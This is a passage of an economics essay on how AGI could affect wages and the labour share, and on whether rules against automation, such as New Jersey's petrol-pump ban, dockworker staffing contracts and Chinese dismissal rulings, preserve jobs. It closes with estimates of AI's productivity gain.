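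A worker's wage settles at *A* times the compute needed to replace that worker. Employers would not pay more, because compute could do the same work for less. They could not pay less for long, because a rival would hire the worker and save on compute. Wages therefore stay above zero as long as compute has other valuable uses.

Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all human work, and each unit produces one unit of output:

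| Compute in machines | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 100 | 80% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows eightyfold from the first row to the last, and all of the increase goes to the owners of compute. Workers are no poorer and nobody has lost a job, but the labour share falls towards zero because wages stay at 100 while output grows. The formula holds only after firms have automated all bottleneck work, so the first row illustrates the arithmetic and need not match any real stage of the transition.

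It is hard to tell how far away the last row is. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can together perform about 10²¹ operations a second, that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and that computers might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all computers, and compute would have to grow by that factor before the labour share fell to half. But AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. It is unknown how many of these agents it would take to replace one worker.

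People may keep all the supplementary work, but their wages have the same ceiling. If hotel staff earned more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, hotels would replace them. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary and that firms will never automate it. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported this possibility as a conclusion, but Restrepo's model doesn't estimate how much work is supplementary.

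### Comparative advantage between people and AI

The usual argument that people will keep their jobs rests on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do the task than another producer would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse than AI at everything.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith illustrates this with a doctor. One gigaflop of compute (a measure of computing power) could produce $1,000 of value in a medical appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. If the doctor sees the patient and the AI does engineering, they produce $2,200 in total. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which Smith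 assumes is not much. So the doctor keeps the job, although the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that if AI made society extremely rich, people would be willing to pay $2,000 for the appointment.

Restrepo agrees that the doctor may keep working, but he rejects the idea that AI would leave medicine to people. As compute grows, engineering becomes plentiful, while the number of doctors still limits the number of appointments. Extra medicine becomes more valuable relative to extra engineering, until a gigaflop is worth as much in the clinic as in the engineering office. From then on, AI does both. A gigaflop does five times as much medical work as the doctor does in an hour, so the doctor's hour is worth a fifth of a gigaflop, however badly people want appointments. Similarly, in trade theory, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country makes both goods and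 its costs set their relative price.

The remaining disagreement is about the value of a gigaflop. Smith expects it to rise without limit, because a richer society will always find better uses for AI. In Restrepo's basic model, it settles at a constant, *A*, because doubling compute only doubles output.

An extension of that model gives Smith some support. If AI also does scientific research, better technology keeps raising what each unit of compute produces. In the model, wages then grow too, but more slowly than output. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year, then for one plausible-looking value of the parameter that governs how quickly new ideas get harder to find (β = 2), wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent. Workers would become rich by present standards, but their share of income would still fall towards zero.

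### If replacing a worker takes less and less compute

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, but so far it has been falling fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. About a factor of 3 comes from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the total drop at a factor of 13 a year.

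Buyers have not necessarily seen such savings. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the cost per completed task had stopped falling because newer models "reason" at length and use more tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, while Zhu's measure reflects how much text models now use to finish a task. The factor of 3 for algorithms is closest to what matters in Restrepo's model because it measures the amount of compute rather than its price.

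If AI becomes twice as efficient at everything, wages do not change. Replacing a worker takes half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so in the formula *H* halves and *A* doubles. The labour share still falls, because the compute in existing machines now produces more.

A worker's wage falls if the compute needed to replace them falls faster than the average for all work. Suppose the compute needed to replace an accountant falls to a tenth of its old level, while the average falls to a third. Each unit of compute then produces three times as much, so the accountant's wage falls to three tenths of its old level. If replacing a nurse takes as much compute as before, the nurse's wage triples. The benchmarks behind these estimates test skills such as mathematics, science and programming, so they do not measure whether AI is getting more efficient at physical work.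 If it is not, these trends threaten the wages of office workers more than those of nurses or plumbers.

### If machines compete for land and energy

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot push total wages below what they would be without it. Some workers could always set up a zone with no AGI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy they would do so if it paid better, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as those workers could earn inside it. The argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources, and Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone also needs land or energy and AI companies can outbid it.

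He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would not necessarily help a worker who rents a flat, since the gains could go to landowners. In *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that scarce minerals could limit growth with or without AGI.

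The decline of horses is the usual warning that comparative advantage may not protect workers. When cars arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but keeping them took up city land and people's time. Owners found better uses for both, and the number of horses collapsed.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard production function to show how this could happen to people:

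*Y* = *T* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is capital, *W* is land, *T* is the level of technology, and the exponents add to 1. Suppose *c* is 0.1, so a tenth of income goes to landowners. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, output grows only about 500-fold, and the wage per worker halves. Technology would have to become twice as productive to keep the wage from falling.

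Barnett thinks technology could do that for many years, since AGI would speed up research. But productivity cannot grow forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Without AGI, hunger sets a floor under wages, because if they fall too low the population shrinks and labour becomes scarce again. AI workers remove that floor, since they can keep working at wages that would not feed a person.

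Comparative advantage implies that people can gain from trade, but not that they will earn enough to eat. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. These are personal judgements, not results of the model.

Smith shares the worry about energy but thinks chips may remain the tighter limit, because the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. To be safe, he favours some restriction on the land and energy that data centres can use. Such a law would slow AI without stopping any employer from replacing workers, so it falls between regulating automation to preserve jobs and moving to a new economic system.

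### If people want to deal with people

Restrepo's first assumption covers even work that seems to need a human. If patients prefer a human therapist, he treats this as a shortcoming of the AI that enough compute could overcome, perhaps with an AI that knows each patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He suggests that few parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch.

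Thompson and colleagues object that some services would be pointless without people. Spectators, for example, watch athletes partly because they care about human struggle. The economist Phil Trammell makes a similar point about concerts in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* and calls such goods "human-intrinsic".

Whether these goods could keep the labour share up depends on how much people would spend on them as they got richer. If people always spent 5 per cent of their income on human work, the labour share could never fall below 5 per cent. In an economy with an output of 10,000, workers would earn at least 500, instead of the 100 in the last row of the table. But if everyone wanted only ten concerts a year, spending on musicians could fall to almost nothing as a share of income.

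Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health care, education and entertainment. This is only mildly encouraging for jobs, since these industries may employ many people today because nothing else can yet do the work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a different reason why people would remain necessary: someone has to decide what AI should do, check its work and accept liability for it. If AI output grew faster than people could check it, the economy would fill up with work that looked useful but did damage. This is a serious concern for the coming years. As a reply to Restrepo, though, the argument contradicts his first assumption, under which some amount of compute could do any work, including checking.

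### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate how the economy might reach the end state that Restrepo's main results describe. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines take over more demanding tasks as technology improves, but using the technology also takes capital, which households build up by saving.

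Wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast saving adds to capital. More capital raises wages by giving workers more to work with in the tasks that still need people. More automation raises wages at first by making the economy more productive, but eventually lowers them as workers crowd into the few tasks that are left. Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

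The main simulations cover four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise along with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
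| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay constant. The paper's parameter values imply that this constant wage is about 36 per cent of the starting wage.

That is compatible with Restrepo's result that workers as a group cannot lose, because his result compares them with workers in an economy with no compute. Korinek and Suh's model gives a similarly low baseline, since the wage after full automation is the same as in an economy where machines do nothing. Today's workers earn more than that because they have machines to work with, so their wages could fall by almost two thirds without contradicting Restrepo's result. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They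 cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job.

Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise again after a collapse if machines also automate research, because technology then advances faster. But when they add a scarce resource that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society might reserve for people. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. But human judges might become hard to justify if AI judges were clearly fairer. A government could also slow automation generally to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start doing so in year 14. Wages would keep growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all of the output it could have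 had.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if AI can already do a job but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, a breakthrough can replace a group of workers at once. When AI becomes able to do the last task that a group's skills are good for, the group's wages drop immediately to the cost of replacing its members with AI, because they have no other work to move to.

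Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two and think the transition could be slow. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

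One of their examples is now out of date. To show that some abilities might take enormous amounts of compute, they cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules on which the best AI had scored 16 per cent and the average person 62 per cent. AI scores have since risen far above 16 per cent.

### When people would stop working

Even before AGI, AI can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI, which measures how easily firms can swap one for the other. More AI lowers the labour share if this elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is also above 1 divided by the share of income that goes to physical capital. If that share is a third, for example, any elasticity between 1 and 3 means that more AI raises wages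 and lowers the labour share.

Restrepo, like Korinek and Suh, assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work, so their models cannot produce mass unemployment, however good AI becomes. Mass unemployment would need another cause. A minimum wage above the cost of replacing a worker with AI would cause it, because employers would buy compute instead. So would wages too low to cover food, rent and commuting.

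People might also stop working because they no longer needed the money. In the last row of the first table, wages are 1 per cent of all income. If everyone owned an equal share of the compute, a typical household would get 99 per cent of its income without working, and many people would not take a full-time job for the remaining 1 per cent. If a few families owned all the compute, everyone else would have to work for the same wages as before. In this example, more people would be likely to stop working if ownership were widespread, and they would be well off.

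In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still expect most people to be much better off because they also have income from sources such as investments. Their company sells automation, so they have a financial interest in an optimistic forecast. Their argument is sound for people who own enough assets or receive enough from those who do, but someone whose only income is a wage would be destitute.

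## Whether rules against automation keep people in work

Premise 2 is that strict regulation would preserve the paid work that AI would otherwise remove. A rule can protect everyone it covers without making this premise true, because the premise is about total employment across society. If a law saves 500 bank clerks' jobs but the banks then stop recruiting school-leavers, or lose customers to foreign rivals, total employment may be no higher than it would have been without the law.

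Lawmakers and unions have mostly used four kinds of rule. (A tax on automation would also discourage firms from replacing people, but would not forbid it.)

| Rule | Who keeps a job | Who pays | How employers can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a machine | People who do the work by hand | Customers, through prices | Move the work to a place with no ban |
| Minimum staffing | Holders of the posts that the rule requires | Customers and owners | Do less of the activity, or leave the market |
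| Limits on dismissal | Current employees | Owners and people looking for work | Hire fewer people and wait for others to leave |
| Duty to give notice or bargain | Workers who can put pressure on the employer | Owners, if workers win concessions | Give notice and carry on |

### Petrol pumps and driverless lorries

New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. The law cites the danger of fire, according to CBS News, although legislators passed it during fierce price wars between filling stations. Its defenders now argue that it protects jobs. Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push* quotes Craig Coughlin, speaker of the lower house, who refused to allow a vote on repeal and warned that "thousands and thousands of jobs" would be lost.

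A filling station has to be where the drivers are, so its owner cannot move the work to another state. The ban also covers every station in New Jersey, so none can undercut its neighbours by dropping its attendants. Drivers pay at least some of the cost of the attendants through the price of petrol, and most seem content with that. In FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026), 64 per cent of voters wanted to keep full service and 24 per cent wanted self-service, compared with 63 and 23 per cent in 2012.

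But stations can struggle to fill the jobs the ban creates. Michigan Public's *Amid high gas prices, N.J. weighs lifting its self-service gas ban* (2022) describes stations that shut some pumps because owners could not hire enough attendants. One owner told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) that he had to close in the middle of the day, and an association of nearly 1,000 small fuel retailers backed a bill to allow self-service. When labour is that scarce, most attendants could presumably find other work, so the ban affects which jobs people do more than how many people are employed.

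Oregon banned self-service gas in 1951 and lifted the ban in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) describes Oregon's law as more relaxed than New Jersey's. New Jersey's ban is still in force, although a bill in the 2026–27 session, the *Motorist Fueling Choice and Convenience Act*, would let drivers choose self-service. Even a ban that lasts this long protects only a small share of jobs. New Jersey has more than four million jobs, so 10,000 attendants would hold about one in 400.

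California banned heavy driverless vehicles for about a decade. During that time developers moved their testing elsewhere, and California fell well behind Texas and Arizona, as CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* notes. The ban may have protected few drivers' jobs, because for most of the decade no company had a lorry that could replace a driver. California lost some of the work of developing the lorries because of the ban, and the technology kept improving.

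The state's Department of Motor Vehicles ended the ban on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies must start with a safety driver in the cab, and heavy vehicles must cover 500,000 miles in each phase of testing before they can go into commercial use, Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. In August the Californian branch of the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules. Within days Aurora and Kodiak had the first permits to test driverless lorries in the state, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

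The two sides in the lawsuit disagree about how many jobs the rules would eliminate. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union claims the rules could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 drivers' jobs. According to the union, the DMV said that the change would cost people and businesses $5.8 million and was unlikely to eliminate any jobs in California. The union's figure would require driverless lorries to replace nearly every driver, so it is an upper limit. The DMV's forecast is hard to believe beyond the testing phase, because much of the saving from a driverless lorry comes from not paying a driver.

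The ban could return. According to the Teamsters (2026), Xavier Becerra promised during his 2026 campaign for governor to reverse the rules on heavy vehicles. The union also cites a poll in which four in five Californian voters wanted a human operator in every self-driving lorry and delivery vehicle.

### People alongside the machine

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to keep human safety drivers in heavy self-driving lorries for at least five years, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023) reported. In Minneapolis, the city council wanted driverless taxis to carry a human "safety monitor" paid at least the minimum wage, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and in October 2026 the council failed to override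 him, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) describes a Boston proposal to require a human operator in the car and a study of the effect on ride-share drivers.

A rule requiring human monitors mostly protects existing drivers. Suppose a taxi ride costs $20, of which $12 goes to the driver, and a computer can do the driving for $5. A driverless ride then costs $13. If the company must also pay a monitor $8, the ride costs $21, and the company has no reason to offer it. The rule then works as a ban. Existing drivers keep their jobs, passengers still pay $20, and nobody hires monitors.

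Staffing rules can create jobs if the machine is still worth using with the extra workers. The US dockworkers who had demanded a ban on port automation settled for such a rule. Their contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports from Boston to Texas, according to FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*, and runs until 30 September 2030. It raises top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, Fortune (2025) reports.

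Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the deal bars employers from installing equipment that is "devoid of human interaction", a limit the union already had. If the two sides cannot agree on other new technology, an arbitrator decides. Employers can keep adding semi-automated cranes, which move without human input for part of their path, as long as they create one job for each crane, including those already in place.

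A guarantee of one job per crane secures fewer jobs than the cranes remove. At a conventional terminal, each crane needs at least one operator. At a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video link, and employers can assign several cranes to one person. The guaranteed jobs there are in maintenance. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has. If the guarantee covers all 152 cranes, it secures 152 jobs, regardless of how many operators the port eventually needs.

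The union has also negotiated compensation for work lost to machines. Since 1960, shippers have paid dockworkers a "container royalty" on each ton of cargo, to make up for jobs lost when standard containers replaced loose goods. The new contract removes a limit on these payments, which could bring each worker at the busiest ports tens of thousands of dollars more a year. The payments give dockworkers a share of the gains from automation, but they don't help people who would have become dockworkers if the port had not automated.

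Hollywood's writers have limits on AI as well as staffing rules. The agreement that ended their 2023 strike included guidelines on AI, and 99 per cent of voting members of their union, the Writers Guild of America, approved it (Michigan Public, 2023). Studios may not treat AI as a writer or make a writer use it. Members approved a successor agreement in April 2026, with 90 per cent in favour (WGA, 2026).

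According to the Writers Guild of America's summary of its new contract, the protections of 2023 will stay in force until May 2030, and studios must notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. The contract also requires more pay-television and streaming series to employ two writers during production, besides the showrunner. But it cannot require studios to make those series, and the same summary says that a contraction of the industry has reduced the number of jobs.

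### Making dismissal expensive

Chinese courts and arbitrators have let employers use AI but not treat it as a reason for dismissal. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the best-known ruling. A technology company paid a worker surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640) to check the output of AI models. When AI took over the checking, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan. Zhou refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, roughly a year's pay.

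Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes the contract impossible to perform. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that this typically means events such as a merger or a relocation, and that the arrival of AI did not qualify. It also held that a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. In an earlier case in Beijing, the employee had collected map data by hand since 2009, and the employer automated collection in 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The arbitrators reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive, so it could not make the employee bear the risk.

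Neither decision stops a company from automating. Zhou asked for higher compensation and won it, so replacing him cost the company more, but the ruling did not keep a person in the post. According to Fortune (2026), the Hangzhou court also noted that the company had not cited grounds such as downsizing or operational difficulties. A company whose business was shrinking might therefore win a similar case.

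The best American evidence on protection from dismissal comes from the decades after 1970, when state courts began to recognise exceptions to the rule that an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason. Because states did so at different times, *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) could compare businesses before and after the change with businesses in other states. After courts adopted the protections, fewer workers moved into and out of jobs, and fewer new firms opened. Manufacturing plants used more capital per worker, and their total factor productivity fell.

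The rise in capital per worker weakens the case for using dismissal law to hold back machines, because a firm that needs to expand has a reason to buy equipment instead of hiring if new employees are hard to dismiss. However, Autor and colleagues also found that employment grew strongly after the protections took effect. They called this a puzzle and their results tentative, since theory gives no clear reason why making dismissal more expensive would cause strong job growth.

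*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) found the opposite for one of the exceptions. It estimated that employment rates fell by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent where courts treated an employer's assurances of job security as an implied contract. It found no robust effect from the other two exceptions. Dismissal protection therefore probably had a small effect on total employment, which may have been positive or negative. None of these rules targeted automation, and all were much weaker than a law forbidding firms to replace people with AI.

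### Notices that nobody files

Most of the American laws and bills of 2026 on AI layoffs only require employers to report them. California's SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September, requires firms to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure. It does not change the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October.

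New York, which has the longest experience, added a question about AI to its layoff notices in 2025, and no employer cited AI in the following year. Across the United States, the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the cuts it recorded. The two counts cover different places and periods. Firms may also exaggerate AI's role to investors, and those that promote their use of AI to shareholders may prefer not to name it on a government form. Giella quotes an employment lawyer who doubts the form will mean much without clear guidance on what counts.

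Other bills would collect more information. New York's legislature has passed one that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, and in August its sponsor was still urging the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). A New Jersey bill combines reports of AI job cuts with rewards for retraining (Bergeron, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*, 2026). In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. These measures could improve the poor data on AI and jobs, and 60 days' warning helps someone who has to find new work, but they would prevent layoffs only if publicity embarrassed employers into reconsidering.

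A duty to bargain helps workers more if they can stop the business. The dockworkers shut container shipping on two coasts for three days. Accounts staff whose work AI can already do have no such power, because a strike would give their employer a reason to automate sooner.

### The people firms never hire

Laws against dismissal protect people who already have jobs. A firm that uses AI instead of advertising a trainee post does not break these laws, and the person it would have hired does not know they have lost anything. To enforce a rule against this, a court would need to establish how many people the firm would have hired without AI, which the firm itself may not know.

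Employers can also reduce their staff gradually. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that under a hiring freeze, firms take on fewer young people without more workers leaving, and that a firm can shrink its junior staff by not replacing those who leave. It cites French evidence that in jobs highly exposed to AI, firms hire fewer young workers on permanent contracts and also end fewer of their contracts, as one would expect if employers adjusted by hiring less.

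The pattern appears in several countries with different laws. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that researchers have found falling employment or hiring among young people in exposed occupations in both the United States, where dismissal is easy, and Sweden, where it is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI slowed hiring, especially for junior posts. Remote work and interest rates may explain part of these declines, but where AI is responsible, stricter rules on dismissal would have done little to prevent them.

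Rules against automation might leave some jobs unprotected, as a simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) shows. It models an economy of 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. A firm replaces an employee if the saving on wages over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal. An AI system that costs 70 per cent of a human wage saves 0.3 of a wage per period, or 3.6 wages over 12 periods, so a dismissal cost of 2 wages does not deter the firm, but a cost of 8 does.

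With the lower dismissal cost, the arrival of AI leaves 12.2 fewer people in work. The higher dismissal cost ends dismissals, but employment still falls by 5.0 because AI fills some of the openings that people would have filled. If AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody even at the lower dismissal cost, but 27.7 fewer people have jobs. Firms expand less when AI is expensive, and AI still takes many of the vacancies because it applies constantly and never waits for a better offer.

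The simulation uses invented parameters and fixed wages, so these numbers are not a forecast. It also assumes that firms hire just as readily when workers would be hard to dismiss later. If real firms become more reluctant to hire, strict protection would save fewer jobs than it does in the simulation.

A staffing rule is better for newcomers because it protects the post rather than the person in it. When someone in a guaranteed maintenance job at a port retires, the employer has to find a replacement. But such a rule has to be tied to something countable, such as a crane or a television series. It would be hard to write one for a marketing department whose size, duties and job titles change every year.

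### What happens to firms that do not automate

An employer that keeps its staff can still have to lay them off later if a rival automates and takes its customers. Studies of industrial robots show how this happens. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) examined about 55,000 French manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were mostly large and employed about a fifth of the manufacturing workforce. Their productivity rose and their labour share fell, while their employment grew about 11 per cent more than that of comparable firms.

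The firms that adopted robots added jobs, but their competitors shrank. When adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's own employment fell by about 2.5 per cent. The losses outweighed the gains, and a 20-point rise in adoption across an industry was associated with a fall of about 3.2 per cent in its employment.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found a similar division in *Robots and Firms* (2021), which followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years and employment by about 10 per cent, so output per worker rose by roughly 9 to 14 per cent. Labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Firms without robots lost many jobs. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to buy robots, so some adopters might have grown anyway, although both studies tried to allow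 for such differences.

The results provide evidence both for and against premise 2. A rule that binds one firm or region can destroy the jobs it was supposed to save, because customers move to competitors that the rule does not cover. But if robots reduced employment across the whole French industry, a rule that stopped every competitor from using them might have preserved some of the lost jobs. The rule would also have to cover foreign manufacturers who sell to the same customers. France cannot forbid robots in Korean factories, and as a member of the European Union it cannot set its own tariffs.

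AI makes it easier to move much office work abroad. A car factory takes years to move, while a company can buy translation, bookkeeping or customer support from abroad over the internet within weeks. If a country banned AI in its accountancy firms, clients could send their accounts to a foreign firm that used it. To prevent this, the country would also have to restrict imports of services, and customs officers cannot tell from a finished set of accounts whether a person prepared it.

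### Where job-preserving rules can work

Rules that require human labour are most likely to keep people in work when customers have to buy the service locally and have no close substitute. New Jersey's petrol stations meet these conditions fairly well, although a driver who buys an electric car can charge it at home and no longer needs an attendant. Care homes, schools, local buses and hospital wards are similarly protected from distant competitors, and they employ far more people than petrol stations.

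To protect jobs, the rule also has to cover all the relevant competitors. The dockworkers' contract applies to ports along two coasts, so Savannah cannot take Charleston's cargo by operating without dockworkers. A contract at a single port would have been much weaker. Importers can still send some containers through the Pacific coast, where a separate union's agreement allows fully autonomous cranes, but that route is inconvenient for goods bound for Boston.

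Whether a staffing rule preserves jobs also depends on who pays for the extra labour. If the rule raises the price of a service and customers are sensitive to price, they will buy less of it, and some of the protected jobs will disappear. When the government is the customer, as it often is for schools and hospitals, taxpayers pay, and the jobs last as long as voters accept the cost.

Finally, inspectors must be able to tell whether an employer complies. They can easily see whether a petrol station has an attendant or a bus has a driver, but it is much harder to tell whether a legal team of eight would have been a team of twelve without AI, or whether an employee who signs a report has done more than glance at it. A law requiring a human signature could preserve the signatory's job while AI took over the work of everyone who used to prepare the report.

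Such rules could therefore keep many people employed in local, visible services, at least in a country willing to pay for them. This partly supports premise 2, since these services account for a large share of jobs in rich countries. The premise is much weaker for office work that firms can buy from anywhere, which is the work most exposed to AI. Protecting that work would require restricting foreign services and closely supervising ordinary firms, which goes well beyond any of the American laws and bills on AI layoffs.

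## How much output AI adds and how much a restriction would forgo

A rule that keeps people doing work a machine could do more cheaply gives up the saving. According to premise 3, strict regulation would forfeit most of AI's productivity gain, but the size of that loss depends on the size of the gain. Giving up all of a 1 per cent gain would make little difference to a country, while giving up a tenth of a gain that doubled its output would lose it ten times as much.

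### From cost savings to national output

Economists often estimate the gain with a rule known as Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on them

If a country spends 2 per cent of its GDP on bookkeeping and AI cuts the cost by a quarter, the country gets the same bookkeeping for 1.5 per cent of GDP. The people and equipment this frees can produce something else worth the other 0.5 per cent. The theorem ignores any further gains from moving workers and equipment between tasks. In a competitive economy, that is reasonable for small changes, because firms already use their resources where they are worth most, but it is less reasonable for large ones.

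In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) applied the theorem to the United States. Tasks exposed to AI made up about 20 per cent of the country's work, measured by wages. Research on computer vision suggested that AI could profitably do 23 per cent of these tasks within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Two experiments with generative AI suggested savings of 27 per cent of labour costs, or 14.4 per cent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a total gain of 0.66 per cent over the ten years.

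Acemoglu lowered the estimated productivity gain to 0.53 per cent because the experiments had covered tasks that AI learns easily. GDP would rise slightly more, by about 1 per cent, because firms would also invest in more equipment.

This was an early forecast, based on experiments from 2023, and it depends heavily on the 23 per cent. If AI could profitably do every exposed task, the same calculation would give 2.9 per cent. Acemoglu also left out AI's effect on science because he expected no large-scale scientific advances from it within ten years. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that in October 2026 Acemoglu acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to use them in production.

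*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) put newer numbers into the formula and estimated a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years. It multiplied the exposed share of tasks (19.9 per cent) by a productivity effect of 175.1 per cent and by labour's share of costs (57 per cent). The result differs from Acemoglu's partly because it treats higher output per hour as a cost saving. When a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, the labour cost of each unit falls by 64 per cent, and no saving can exceed 100 per cent. With 64 per cent in the formula, the gain is about 7 per cent. The calculation also assumes that firms can profitably use AI for every exposed task. Using Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent of exposed tasks as well would bring the gain below 2 per cent.

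Most other forecasts fall between these extremes. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists several, including Filippucci and Schief's estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in OECD countries, and Haskel's estimate of 0.1 to 0.5 points worldwide. The US Congressional Budget Office included only 0.1 points in its forecast for 2026 to 2036, according to the think tank AEI. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted 1.5 points a year, which would add up to about 16 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu cites this as an example of a high forecast.

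### Investment and productivity in 2026

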